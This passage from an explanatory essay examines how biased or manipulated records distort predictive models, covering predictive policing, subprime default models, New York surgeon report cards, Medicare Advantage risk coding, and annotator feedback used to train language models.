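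The "dirty data" they were looking for is a much broader category than manipulated records. It includes any data that unlawful or biased policing produced or influenced. An accurate report of an illegal stop counts as dirty data, as does a false record of a drug offence based on drugs an officer planted. Correcting every false entry would fix the drug record but leave the illegal stops in the file, where they would still make heavily policed neighbourhoods look more criminal.

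Chicago is the strongest of Richardson and colleagues' three case studies because the city disclosed much of what went into its model. The Strategic Subject List scored people on their risk of becoming a victim or offender in a shooting or homicide. The police used some version of it from 2012, and the data the city released in 2017 covered 398,684 people. Its inputs included past arrests for violent, weapons and drug offences, age at the latest arrest, and gang affiliation. Federal investigators who reviewed police records from 2011 to 2016 found that officers had falsely described incidents in their reports, and that some of these reports had led to false arrests and convictions. The scores were therefore based partly on arrests by a department that had made some false ones, though the number of false arrests behind the scores is unknown. The researchers also note that 56 per cent of Black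 men under 30 in Chicago had a score, and that this was the group most affected by the unlawful policing. Bad arrests may have raised these men's scores, but lawful arrests or real exposure to gun violence could also explain the pattern.

The link between police misconduct and the model's results is less direct in New Orleans. The city began using software from the data-mining firm Palantir in 2012, a year after federal investigators reported excessive force, unlawful arrests and serious irregularities in the police department's data. Officials' presentation slides list police reports, calls for service and field interview cards among the system's sources, and Richardson and colleagues found no sign that anyone had cleaned the data first. The system picked out mostly young African American men, whom the police had disproportionately targeted. Richardson and colleagues infer from this overlap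 that the misconduct influenced the results, but they concede that there can be "additional or alternative explanations".

In Maricopa County, the main concern is that biased police records may have reached other agencies' predictive systems through shared data. A federal court found that the sheriff's office had made racially biased traffic stops, but there is no evidence that the office ran a predictive system itself. Four cities in the county used or tried one, and at least two of them had access to a regional platform that carried the sheriff's data. It is unconfirmed whether their forecasts used any of that data. Federal investigators also concluded that distrust of the sheriff's office made victims and witnesses less willing to report crimes, so the county's records were probably incomplete as well as biased.

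Richardson and colleagues showed that unreliable police records and predictive systems existed in the same places at the same time and that, in Chicago, the score used that kind of record. They did not measure a change in any model's predictions. Measuring the effect would require comparing a forecast fitted to the records as the police filed them with one fitted to corrected records. Brantingham's experiment imitated this comparison by deleting and adding crimes, but he devised the alterations himself. Secrecy about the systems is a large part of why the effect is difficult to measure. The problem may also continue after the misconduct ends, because none of the legal agreements that Richardson and colleagues reviewed restricted later use of data from the years of misconduct.

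### Subprime mortgages and the missing interview

Researchers have measured in detail how a model failed in mortgage lending, but they disagree about why. American lenders made subprime mortgages to borrowers with weak credit and turned many of these loans into securities for investors, a practice called securitisation. The securitised share of new subprime loans rose from about 30 per cent in 1997 to almost 85 per cent in 2006. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argue that this growth in securitisation changed what lenders bothered to find out.

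Rajan and colleagues distinguish hard information, which a lender can document and pass on, from soft information, which an outsider cannot verify. A credit score is hard information, while a loan officer's impression that an applicant may soon lose their job is soft. Suppose two applicants have the same credit score, and an interview would reveal that one of them is a bad risk. A lender that keeps its loans has good reason to pay for the interview, but a lender that sells them does not, because the buyer sees only the score and pays the same for both loans. In Rajan and colleagues' theoretical model, investors understand this and pay less for every loan with that score, but the lower price doesn't restore the lender's reason to hold the interview.

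By definition, outsiders cannot observe soft information, so the evidence that lenders stopped collecting it is indirect. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios (the loan as a share of the house's value) explained about 3 per cent of the variation in interest rates on new loans in 1997 and almost 50 per cent by 2006. Interest rates for borrowers with the same credit score also moved closer together, especially at low scores. If lenders had knowingly taken on riskier borrowers and charged them for it, the rates should have spread out.

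In their main test, Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to about 267,000 subprime loans from 1997 to 2000. The model used the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate and terms of the loan to predict whether a borrower would default within two years. They then applied it, with the same weights, to loans from later years. The predicted rates below are the actual rates minus the average errors they report.

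| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Share of defaults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 25% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 33% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 42% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 56% |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 70% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 77% |

Judging by the features in the model, the loans were becoming safer between 2001 and 2004. Predicted defaults halved while the average credit score rose from 611 to 639.

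The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios, for whom an interview would have been most informative. They were also larger for "low-documentation" borrowers, who had not proved their income, than for fully documented borrowers. The researchers compared the two groups by refitting the model every year on all the earlier loans. The groups' errors were about the same for 2001 and 2002, but for 2006 the model underpredicted the default rate by 20.1 percentage points among low-documentation borrowers and 9.8 points among fully documented borrowers. As a check, the researchers ran the same kind of test on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, when securitisation was still fairly low, and the average error was under one point.

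Falling house prices are a rival explanation for the errors, and they clearly matter. Rajan and colleagues gave the refitted model the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known. This reduced the average error from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 points for 2006 loans, but made little difference for loans from 2001 to 2004.

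None of this requires a false record. A borrower's credit score could be accurate while the people who got loans at that score became worse risks. The lender stops turning away applicants whose weakness doesn't appear in the file, which is the reverse of surgeons declining frail patients. In *The failure of models that predict failure*, the published version of the paper, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) describe an incentive to make loans that look good on the reported traits even when unreported ones are bad. This gaming ruins a model fitted to older loans, but it is a real change in lending. They had also checked whether borrowers were inflating their credit scores. An inflated score should drop soon after the loan. In a separate data set, such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, whereas the default model had done worst at low ones.

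Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, report that sellers of mortgages misstated the borrower's housing equity in 7 to 14 per cent of loans, and that these loans defaulted at a rate 70 per cent higher than similar ones. Griffin and Maturana (2016), in *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?*, looked for three signs of misreporting: second loans missing from the records, borrowers who falsely claimed that they would live in the house, and inflated appraisals. About 48 per cent of the loans had at least one of these signs, and those loans were 51 per cent more likely to become delinquent.

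An inflated appraisal corrupts the loan-to-value ratio, a feature in mortgage models. A $90,000 loan on a $100,000 house has a ratio of 90 per cent, but if the appraiser values the house at $105,000, the file shows 86 per cent. Kruger and Maturana (2021), in *Collateral misreporting in the residential mortgage-backed security market*, found that appraisals for the mortgages behind these securities were on average 5 per cent above automated valuations. Among appraisals for house purchases, 45 per cent matched the purchase price exactly and almost none fell below it. Loans with high appraisals were more likely to become delinquent and had higher interest rates, but the high appraisals had essentially no effect on the price of the securities. This suggests that lenders had noticed something that the buyers of the securities missed or ignored.

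A rough calculation suggests that misreporting of this kind explains only a small part of the default model's failure. If 14 per cent of loans are misreported and default 70 per cent more often than similar loans, they raise the overall default rate by about a tenth. The same calculation with Griffin and Maturana's broader figures gives an increase of about a quarter, but actual defaults on 2006 loans were more than four times the number predicted. Griffin and Maturana also found that misreporting was about as common in fully documented loans as in low-documentation ones, so it doesn't readily explain why the model did so much worse on low-documentation loans. These studies measured how misreported loans performed but didn't measure how the false entries changed a fitted model's weights.

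*Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013), a post on the Atlanta Federal Reserve's Real Estate Research blog, argues in response to an early version of Piskorski and colleagues' paper that any deception had little or no effect on investors' decisions. Even if that is right, a false equity figure still distorts any regression that uses it.

### Default models that failed without private securitisation

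Kiefer and Mayock (2020) raise a more serious objection to Rajan and colleagues in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, a working paper of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the American agency that insures bank deposits. They point out that the earlier evidence came entirely from loans in private securities, a market that collapsed around 2008. If securitisation had caused the models to fail, the models should have worked better after the collapse.

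Kiefer and Mayock used millions of mortgages of all kinds from 2004 to 2016. They fitted a model to the loans from each year and used it to predict defaults in every year, making 169 combinations. The errors were often very large. The model fitted to home-purchase loans from 2006 predicted 37 per cent too few defaults for 2007. The model fitted to 2007 loans predicted 47 per cent too many for 2006 and 363 per cent too many for 2015.

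The failures continued after private securitisation had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock fitted a model to 2009 loans and gave it the actual later figures for unemployment, mortgage rates and house prices, but it still predicted 42 per cent too many defaults on purchase loans from 2015. A random forest, a more flexible method that combines many decision trees, usually did worse than logistic regression. Kiefer and Mayock conclude that the relationship between what a lender knows when making a loan and what later happens to the borrower changes with the economy, so a model fitted in one set of conditions fails in another.

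This shows that a failing default model is not by itself evidence that lenders' incentives have changed. It weakens the rest of Rajan and colleagues' case less. Kiefer and Mayock found too many predicted defaults when conditions improved and too few when they worsened. Rajan and colleagues found too few in every year from 2001 to 2006, including for loans whose first two years passed before national house prices had fallen, and the errors grew most among borrowers whose files contained the least information. A downturn could produce this last pattern if it hurts low-documentation borrowers more, but the gap between them and other borrowers remained after Rajan and colleagues allowed for house prices.

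Lenders also kept selling mortgages after 2008. In the first nine months of 2019, only 2 per cent of new first mortgages went into private securities, but 61 per cent went to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, or into securities backed by the federal agency Ginnie Mae. Kiefer and Mayock describe such buyers as few and well informed, which may have kept lenders more careful. Still, the years after 2008 are not a clean test of what happens when lenders keep their own loans. Most likely, economic conditions changed and lenders also became less selective in ways that the records did not capture.

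### New York's surgeon report cards

Heart surgery comes closer to the padded-clinic example, because hospitals there recorded the features of a model that judged them. In 1989 New York State's health department began collecting clinical records on patients who had coronary bypass operations, and it went on to publish death rates for hospitals and surgeons. Raw death rates would penalise a surgeon who takes the sickest patients. The state therefore uses a logistic regression to estimate each patient's chance of dying from recorded risk factors, such as kidney failure or lung disease. Adding up these chances gives the number of deaths to expect, and then:

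risk-adjusted rate = (actual deaths ÷ expected deaths) × state death rate

Suppose the state's death rate is 3 per cent, and 3 of a surgeon's 100 patients die, as the model predicted. The surgeon's published rate is then 3 per cent. If the hospital records enough extra risk factors to raise the predicted number of deaths to 4, the published rate falls to 2.25 per cent, although the same three patients died.

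*Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (Green and Wintfeld, 1995) found that the share of bypass patients with recorded chronic lung disease rose from about 7 per cent in 1989 to about 17 per cent in 1991. The share with recorded congestive heart failure rose from under 2 per cent to nearly 8 per cent. Patients are unlikely to have become that much sicker in two years.

The state refits its model to these records, using patients from the period each report covers, so any padded entries help set the weights by which it judges surgeons. Refitting limits the damage, because a logistic regression of this type predicts exactly as many deaths in total as occurred among the patients used to fit it. Padding therefore cannot make the whole state look better within a single report, but it can move credit from surgeons whose hospitals record few risk factors to those whose hospitals record many, as it moved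 money between the clinics.

Comparisons across years don't have this safeguard. In 1994, Hannan and colleagues reported that the state's death rate after bypass surgery fell from 3.52 per cent in 1989 to 2.78 per cent in 1992, a drop of 21 per cent, while the risk-adjusted rate fell by 41 per cent. They applied a single model to all four years, so the difference comes from the rise in recorded risk. The 41 per cent figure is fairer if patients really were getting sicker, but if hospitals were only recording more risk, the improvement was closer to 21 per cent, which would still be substantial.

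At least part of the rise may be due to better recording, since the reporting system was new in 1989 and staff may have left out conditions that they later learned to record. The health department also checks samples of the entries against patients' charts, which makes it risky to invent a condition but does less to deter staff from recording a mild cough as lung disease. Green and Wintfeld's counts can't separate better recording from padding, and they don't show how much the model's weights changed.

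The weights might help distinguish better recording from cheating. As in the clinic example, a condition's weight should rise when staff start recording real cases they used to miss, and fall when they add false ones. But newly recorded real cases are probably milder than the ones staff had noticed all along, which would also lower the weight, so a fall would not prove that anyone had cheated.

Both explanations can also be true of the same entry. A hospital that searched its charts for risk factors only because the state was about to publish its death rate would be like the insurer that looks for untreated diabetes.

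## Medicare Advantage: diagnoses reported for payment

Some real insurers in Medicare Advantage behave like the one that searches old charts for untreated diabetes. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 or over and some younger disabled people. Private insurers run the part called Medicare Advantage, which covered 34.9 million people in 2025, 55 per cent of those eligible. The rest were in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, the government instead pays the insurer a fixed sum for each member, which is higher for members who are predicted to cost more. The insurer supplies the diagnoses used to make that prediction.

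### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme, multiplies two numbers:

payment for a member = plan's base rate × member's risk score

The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, describes both in its annual review. According to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), the base rate depends on the insurer's bid and on a ceiling that CMS derives from traditional Medicare's spending in the same county. A risk score of 1 stands for the average person in traditional Medicare, and a score of 1.2 for someone likely to cost 20 per cent more. CMS calculates the score as follows:

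1. The insurer reports the diagnoses its members received during the year in hospital or at face-to-face visits. The medical record has to support each one.
2. CMS sorts the diagnoses into condition categories, which group illnesses with similar costs. Most diagnosis codes fall outside the paying categories and earn nothing. If a member has several grades of the same disease, only the most serious counts.
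3. CMS adds up the weights of the member's categories, a weight for age, sex and circumstances, and extra weights for some combinations of illnesses.
4. It divides the total by a normalisation factor, which keeps the average score in traditional Medicare at 1 as recorded illness there rises over time.
5. It takes off 5.9 per cent, because private plans record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does.

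Diagnoses from 2025 determine the payments for 2026. KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), an explainer from a health policy research organisation, gives the example of a 73-year-old man with heart failure and complicated diabetes. His weights are 0.396 for age and sex, 0.166 for diabetes, 0.360 for heart failure and 0.112 for having both illnesses. (KFF prints the heart-failure weight as 0.336, but its total requires 0.360.) His score is therefore:

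(0.396 + 0.166 + 0.360 + 0.112) ÷ 1.067 × 0.941 = 0.912

At a base rate of $12,000, the plan receives $10,943 for the year. If the insurer reviews his chart and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, it can add a weight of 0.186. His score rises to 1.076 and the payment to $12,911, an increase of 18 per cent that the plan receives whether or not anyone treats his obesity.

### Which records the formula learns from

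CMS fits the formula's weights only to data from traditional Medicare. The current formula uses people's diagnoses from 2018 to predict their costs in 2019, according to CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026). The full *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) adds that traditional Medicare has no equivalent of the chart reviews through which private insurers submit extra diagnoses.

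A private insurer that adds a diagnosis therefore changes an input to the formula but not the data CMS used to fit it. This matches the clinic example in which the training records are honest and the payment records are padded, so the payer overspends. Refitting the formula every year stopped the overspending with the clinics, but it would not do so here because each new fit would again leave out the private plans' records.

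The training records are also an incomplete account of illness. Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors by the procedure, so they have little reason to list every diagnosis. MedPAC notes that when a condition goes unrecorded, the formula attributes its cost to something else, which inflates the weights overall.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people in traditional Medicare have a condition that adds $10,000 to their costs, and that doctors record it for 80 of them. The other 20 raise the average cost of the 920 people without the entry by about $217. The regression therefore adds $217 to the payment for everyone and another $9,783 for each person with the diagnosis recorded. For these 1,000 people, the additions total $1,000,000, which is what the condition costs. If a private insurer has an identical group of members and correctly records all 100 cases, the government pays it about $1,196,000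 for the condition, almost 20 per cent too much.

Reporting incentives have also begun to reach traditional Medicare. Some of its doctors and hospitals belong to accountable care organisations, which share in any savings they make for Medicare and can gain by recording more illness. MedPAC expects these organisations to record fewer diagnoses than private plans, because they lack tools such as chart reviews and because CMS limits how fast their patients' risk scores can grow when it calculates savings. Even so, CMS found that coding in traditional Medicare became more intense between 2019 and 2024. Some of the extra codes may correct earlier omissions, but a formula fitted to the newer records would still reflect entries that an incentive helped produce.

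CMS already uses insurers' reports to fit one version of Medicare's separate formula for prescription drug costs. It fits that version to members of private Medicare Advantage plans, using their diagnoses from 2023. CMS could also fit the main formula to private plans' data. The law keeps the 5.9 per cent reduction in place until CMS bases risk scores on those plans' own diagnoses and costs. That change would let the weights fall to reflect heavier coding, but it would also penalise insurers that code lightly, just as refitting on padded records penalised the honest clinics.

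### How much more the private plans report

Private Medicare plans may attract sicker or healthier people than traditional Medicare does, so comparing the average risk scores of the two groups doesn't show how much extra coding there is. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding: Evidence from Medicare on Squishy Risk Adjustment*, avoided this problem by studying the average score of everyone on Medicare in a county, in either kind of coverage. If people move from traditional Medicare to private plans and both record the same diagnoses, the county's average stays the same no matter who moves. If private plans record more, the average rises as they gain members. For instance, if the true average is 1 and private plans inflate scores by 10 per cent, the county's average would rise from 1.02 to 1.04 as their share of its Medicare population grew from 20 to 40 per cent.

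Geruso and Layton found that private plans generated risk scores 6 to 16 per cent higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. This estimate could be too high if counties became sicker just as private plans grew there. However, one year's diagnoses set the next year's score, so extra coding should raise scores after a delay, and there is no particular reason to expect a general decline in health to follow the same timing.

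MedPAC uses a simpler comparison, which it can repeat for every year and every insurer. It assumes that people in private plans are as ill, on average, as people in traditional Medicare who match them in age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and whether they live in an institution. It attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding. By this measure, private plans' scores were 17 per cent too high in 2023 and 14 per cent too high in 2024. MedPAC projects 10 per cent for 2026, or about 4 per cent after the 5.9 per cent reduction, which would cost the government $22 billion.

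The projection could be very inaccurate. A year earlier, MedPAC expected coding to inflate scores by about 16 per cent in 2025, and it now expects 12 per cent. Most of the revision came from the first data on a new version of the formula and from slower recent growth in scores.

Coding also accounts for the smaller part of what MedPAC regards as overpayment. MedPAC estimates that private plans will cost $76 billion more in 2026 than traditional Medicare would have spent on the same people, and it attributes $57 billion of this to *favourable selection*. People who join private plans tend to cost less than others with the same risk score, which would lead to overpayment even if every diagnosis were correct.

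Coding varies widely among insurers. Among the ten largest in 2024, it ranged from about 8 per cent below the level of traditional Medicare to about 20 per cent above it. Among insurers of all sizes, eight were more than 20 per cent above it. About half of insurers, with 16 per cent of members, coded so lightly that the flat reduction left them worse off than if CMS had made no correction.

Some of the variation comes from how hard insurers look for diagnoses. In 2022, chart reviews were the only source for 9 million of the condition categories that private plans reported. Another 5.7 million came only from health risk assessments, which are questionnaires and check-ups that insurers often arrange in members' homes. MedPAC calculates that these two sources brought in about $34 billion in 2023 and accounted for about half of the extra coding.

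Ownership of doctors' practices seems to affect risk scores too. MedPAC cites a working paper by Meyers and colleagues (2025), who followed patients whose family doctor joined a corporate primary care practice. The patients' risk scores rose by 25 per cent within two years and 35 per cent within five. Their use of care did not rise with these scores, nor did a separate risk score based on the drugs they took, so the patients probably had not become that much sicker.

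### Removing diagnoses and discounting scores

CMS designed its condition categories to be specific enough to "minimize opportunities for gaming or discretionary coding", as Pope and colleagues put it in 2004. A diagnosis is discretionary if a reasonable doctor could record it or leave it out. CMS has since removed categories that private plans reported far more often than traditional Medicare did.

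The largest revision began in 2024 and took full effect in 2026. *What Family Physicians Need to Know About the Wave of 2024 HCC* (Magoon and DomDera, 2023) reports that CMS dropped more than 2,000 diagnosis codes from the paying categories. Protein-calorie malnutrition, stable angina (chest pain on exertion), mild depression and hardening of the aorta no longer count toward payment. MedPAC had found that the fifth of private contracts with the most intense coding recorded angina 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare, which illustrates why CMS acted.

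CMS kept diabetes in the payment model but stopped paying more for complications. The old weights were 0.105 without complications and 0.302 with them, so reporting a complication almost tripled the weight. The new weight is 0.166 either way. Private plans had reported uncomplicated diabetes less often than traditional Medicare did, and complicated diabetes far more often, which suggests that they were moving some patients into the higher-paid category.

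This removes the reward for exaggerating a complication, but it also discards accurate information. Patients with real complications cost more to treat, and the formula now underpays for them and overpays for other diabetics. Magoon and DomDera describe a patient in their early seventies with diabetes, diseased arteries, an amputated toe, malnutrition, heart failure and an irregular heartbeat. The patient's score fell from 2.446 to 1.014, mainly because malnutrition no longer counts and the artery disease and amputation add nothing to the weight for diabetes. CMS rescales the two versions differently, so the payment falls by less than these scores suggest. But a plan with many such patients still loses money on conditions they really have.

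The revision reduced the effect of extra coding. MedPAC scored the same 2024 members under both versions and found that private plans' coding advantage was about 18 per cent under the old version and 9 per cent under the new one. The reduction was greatest for the insurers with the most intense coding, but it varied even among insurers that started at similar levels. Three that had been between 14.5 and 14.9 per cent above traditional Medicare under the old version were 0.5, 8.6 and 11.8 per cent above it under the new one.

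Correa and Patil, in *The Game(ing) isn’t Over*, expect insurers to adapt, because they are still paid more for additional diagnoses. Companies already sell training and specialised AI tools for coding under the new version. Insurers made a similar recovery after the flat reduction, which reached 5.9 per cent in 2018. Their net gain from coding was about 4 per cent in 2018 and 2019, then rose to about 10 per cent by 2022.

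The flat reduction works much like the lower weight in the clinic example. If an insurer codes exactly as traditional Medicare does, it receives 94.1 per cent of what the formula would otherwise pay. If it inflates its scores by 20 per cent, it receives 1.20 × 0.941, or about 113 per cent. MedPAC calculates that a reduction of 9.3 per cent would cancel the average effect in 2026, but it would also cut payments further for the insurers that code least intensively and still leave those that code most intensively with a net gain.

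### The decisions of April 2026

In January 2026, CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Advance Notice* (2026) proposed refitting the formula for 2027 to diagnoses from 2023 and costs from 2024. It also proposed to stop counting diagnoses from "unlinked" chart reviews, which insurers submit without identifying the visit at which a doctor made the diagnosis. In April, the agency adopted the chart-review change but dropped the refit.

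The case for excluding unlinked reviews was strong. Insurers had submitted 88.8 million of them for 2023, and CMS could not match about 85 per cent to a visit by the same patient to the same provider within three days. A diagnosis is supposed to come from a face-to-face visit, and CMS could not tell which visit these records came from. It made an exception for people who change insurers, since the new insurer may be unable to link a diagnosis to a visit that the old one paid for.

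CMS expects the exclusion to lower payments by 1.53 per cent on average. The exclusion does not apply to chart reviews that insurers link to a visit, which supplied about two-thirds of the diagnoses added by chart review in 2022, according to KFF. Insurers could also look for a visit to link to each excluded diagnosis. In a letter about the January proposals, Brookings (2026) told CMS that it would probably need a larger flat reduction even with the exclusion, and a still larger one if insurers recovered most of the excluded diagnoses. CMS also expects changes in membership and coding to raise private plans' average risk score by 2.5 per cent in 2027, which would more than offset the exclusion.

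The rejected refit would have changed the weights considerably. Many commenters objected that 2024 costs included exceptional spending on skin substitutes, which are expensive products for covering wounds. CMS tested the objection by cutting the products' price by 90 per cent and refitting the formula.

| Conditions | Change in weight after refitting | Change with skin substitutes repriced |
|---|---|---|
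| Lung | −14.3% | −12.5% |
| Kidney | −14.3% | −10.7% |
| Psychiatric | −6.7% | −3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Vascular | +18.8% | +12.5% |
| Skin | +42.9% | +9.5% |

The objection was right about skin conditions, where inflated costs had caused most of the increase, but it doesn't explain the falling weights for lung and kidney disease. CMS says more intense coding in traditional Medicare was the "primary driver" of the differences between the two versions, although the pandemic and new technology also contributed. As with the surgeons' risk factors, a falling weight could mean that the extra entries are false or that they record real but milder cases.

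CMS kept the older weights to give insurers more time to adjust to the 2024 revision, but acknowledged that a formula becomes less accurate as it ages. The older weights date from a time when doctors in traditional Medicare recorded fewer diagnoses, so Medicare is likely to overpay for each diagnosis when coding is more complete. The normalisation factor corrects for this on average, but not for each condition.

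### Whether the extra diagnoses are accurate

CMS also left the flat reduction at 5.9 per cent, the legal minimum, and called it sufficient. It gave no estimate when it answered commenters who wanted a larger reduction. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, interprets the agency's position as a rejection of MedPAC's figures in *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare*. CMS staff have separately estimated that excess coding of only 1.5 to 2 per cent would have remained after the reduction if the 2024 formula had applied in 2022. KFF notes that this is compatible with MedPAC's 4 per cent for 2026, because coding usually becomes more intense each year.

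The Better Medicare Alliance (2026), which defends the private plans, objects that a new method nearly quadrupled MedPAC's estimate of overpayments for 2024 when nothing in the programme had changed. This is a fair reason to be cautious about the $76 billion total. It is a weaker objection to the coding estimate, because MedPAC reports that its current method for that estimate gives similar results to a refined version of its old one.

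Insurers can also argue that a longer list of diagnoses may simply be more complete, and MedPAC accepts that this accounts for some of the difference. Commenters who opposed the chart-review exclusion argued that a valid diagnosis can lack a link for technical reasons, and that some chronic illnesses don't lead to a claim every year. CMS replied that insurers must report every service they provide, even if nobody bills for it, and can link a diagnosis to that report.

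Laboratory data and medical records help to test part of this defence. Oseran and colleagues (2025), whose work MedPAC summarises, used them to compare people in private plans with people in traditional Medicare. Diabetes was more common in private plans, but obesity and chronic kidney disease were not. However, a different study found that private plans reported obesity 96 per cent more often than traditional Medicare, and moderate kidney disease 56 per cent more often. The gaps for these two conditions must therefore come mostly from differences in recording, not from sicker members. The comparison does not show whether private plans report too many cases or traditional Medicare too few.

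Audits provide clearer evidence of false entries. Government inspectors examined diagnoses they considered high-risk in at least 30 private contracts and found that medical records did not support 70 per cent of these diagnoses. When an acute stroke appeared on a single physician's record but on no hospital record, the diagnosis was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Usually the patient had suffered a stroke in the past, which does not raise the payment. Because the inspectors selected high-risk diagnoses, the 70 per cent figure is far above any plausible misreporting rate for all diagnoses.

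How much of the extra coding is false therefore remains uncertain, and comparing averages alone cannot separate false diagnoses from more complete coding. But even if every added diagnosis is true, more complete coding does not fully justify the higher payments. CMS sets the price of each diagnosis using records in which doctors left out many cases, which inflates the weights. An insurer that records every case is paid twice for the missing ones, once through the inflated weights and again through the added diagnoses. Better records would make the payments accurate only if CMS fitted the formula to equally complete records.

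### When a source's coding style becomes the standard

Competent coders who read the same notes often choose different codes, so completeness depends on judgement as well as honesty. Shing, Moriarty and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding*, measured how much this affects AI systems that turn clinical notes into diagnosis codes. Developers usually test such a system against one set of human codes and count every difference as an error.

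The researchers compared two teams' codes for the same 110 outpatient visits. On average, the teams shared 73 per cent of the codes that either chose. Professional coders then reviewed every code and judged 90 per cent of one team's and 86 per cent of the other's defensible. Removing the indefensible codes raised agreement only to 77 per cent, so most of the disagreement involved codes that an expert would accept.

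Shing and colleagues call a source's habits its *coding style* and describe it with ten scores from 1 to 5. One score runs from coding only the patient's main complaint to coding every problem in the notes. They used a language model to estimate the style of each of five collections of records from a sample of its notes and human codes. They gave a coding model (Anthropic's Opus 4.8) a written description of that style and tested the model on other notes from the same collection. They scored it by F1, which ranges from 0 to 100 and falls when the model adds codes that are not in the human set or omits codes that are.

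| Records | F1 without a style | F1 with the source's style | F1 with the most minimal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient conversations | 44.5 | 59.1 | 35.2 |
| Outpatient hospital notes | 28.8 | 55.2 | 51.1 |
| Shared notes, first team | 47.7 | 69.6 | 50.7 |
| Shared notes, second team | 45.8 | 65.9 | 54.4 |
| Inpatient discharge summaries | 48.8 | 46.1 | 10.7 |

The largest gain in F1, 26 points, came on outpatient hospital notes that human coders had coded sparingly. Just telling the model to code as little as possible raised F1 by 22 points, so most of the gain did not require a detailed description of the source. The same instruction lowered F1 on outpatient conversations by 9 points. On inpatient summaries, even the matching style didn't help, perhaps because the researchers had designed the ten scores around outpatient notes with far fewer codes. The ten scores also missed much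 of the difference between the two teams, whose average styles came out nearly identical.

Still, the model's medical knowledge was the same in every column, and its measured accuracy changed because it followed the source's conventions more closely in some columns than in others. A developer who tests a system against one insurer's codes is therefore partly testing whether it codes like that insurer. Shing and colleagues cite Geruso and Layton's finding as evidence that coding varies between settings, but they do not try to explain the origin of the styles in their own data, and their experiment does not link those styles to payment. If an insurer's style included upcoding, the same test would score a system higher for reproducing it.

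## Manipulated feedback and test results in AI training

Companies that build language models such as ChatGPT depend on records of which answers were good. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer gets a score as a proxy for its quality, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more common. The scores can come from a reward model fitted to paid annotators' judgements of which of two answers is better, from users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or from automatic tests that check, for example, whether a program works. The recorder can therefore be an annotator, a user or even the model in training.

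### Annotators paid by the task

Annotators often earn a flat sum per item. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement between annotators, points out that this rewards speed over accuracy, because slower, more careful people earn less per hour. An annotator who chooses between two answers without reading them, to finish sooner, is manipulating the record, since they would have judged differently if speed had earned them nothing. Picking the worse answer because of tiredness or a lack of expertise is an honest error.

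Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe a careless annotator as one who sometimes tosses a coin. Suppose the annotator judges a share *q* of the items carefully and tosses a coin for the rest, and a careful judge would prefer answer A with probability *p*. Then:

chance that the record favours A = qp + (1 − q)/2

If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.6, the record favours A only 74 per cent of the time. The gap between two answers' scores in a reward model is commonly taken to be the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. That gap shrinks from about 2.2 to 1.05, so the reward model still ranks A first, but by about half the correct margin.

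Annotators who use a shortcut can do more harm than annotators who choose at random. Suppose careful judges prefer the shorter of two answers 60 per cent of the time, but annotators automatically choose the longer one for 40 per cent of the items. The record then favours the shorter answer only 36 per cent of the time, and the reward model learns to rank longer answers higher. Annotators who use the same shortcut will also agree with each other, and *Counting on Consensus* warns that tight deadlines can raise agreement for the wrong reasons.

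Direct evidence that paid workers cut corners is patchy. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a classifier for machine-written text that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model. The workers could earn more by working faster, and a developer who trained on their summaries as human writing would have been training partly on another model's output. But the task was unusually easy to hand to a language model, so the estimate may not apply to other work.

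*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) uses two datasets that identify spammers among the annotators: 19 of 123 people in a collection of safety ratings, and 40 of 207 in a survey of Mechanical Turk workers. Most public datasets don't identify spammers, so it is unclear how typical these shares are. Removing spammers only partly solves the problem, because the filters distort the distribution of the remaining labels.

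*Bias in the Loop* (2025) provides some contrary evidence. It tested performance-based pay for people who checked AI suggestions, and its results suggest that they were already doing their best without it. But only the top 10 per cent could earn the bonus, so many may have thought they had little chance of getting it. Time spent on the task was also almost unrelated to accuracy, so speed is a weak sign of carelessness.

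### Paying for quality

Checking annotators is difficult because two honest people can prefer different answers. One common method is for a company to hide questions with known answers among the ordinary ones and pay a bonus to annotators who do well on them. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analysed how strategic annotators respond. With enough hidden questions, a diligent annotator is almost certain to pass, and so can put in slightly less effort. As the company adds hidden questions, the annotator's effort moves towards the lowest level that earns the bonus.

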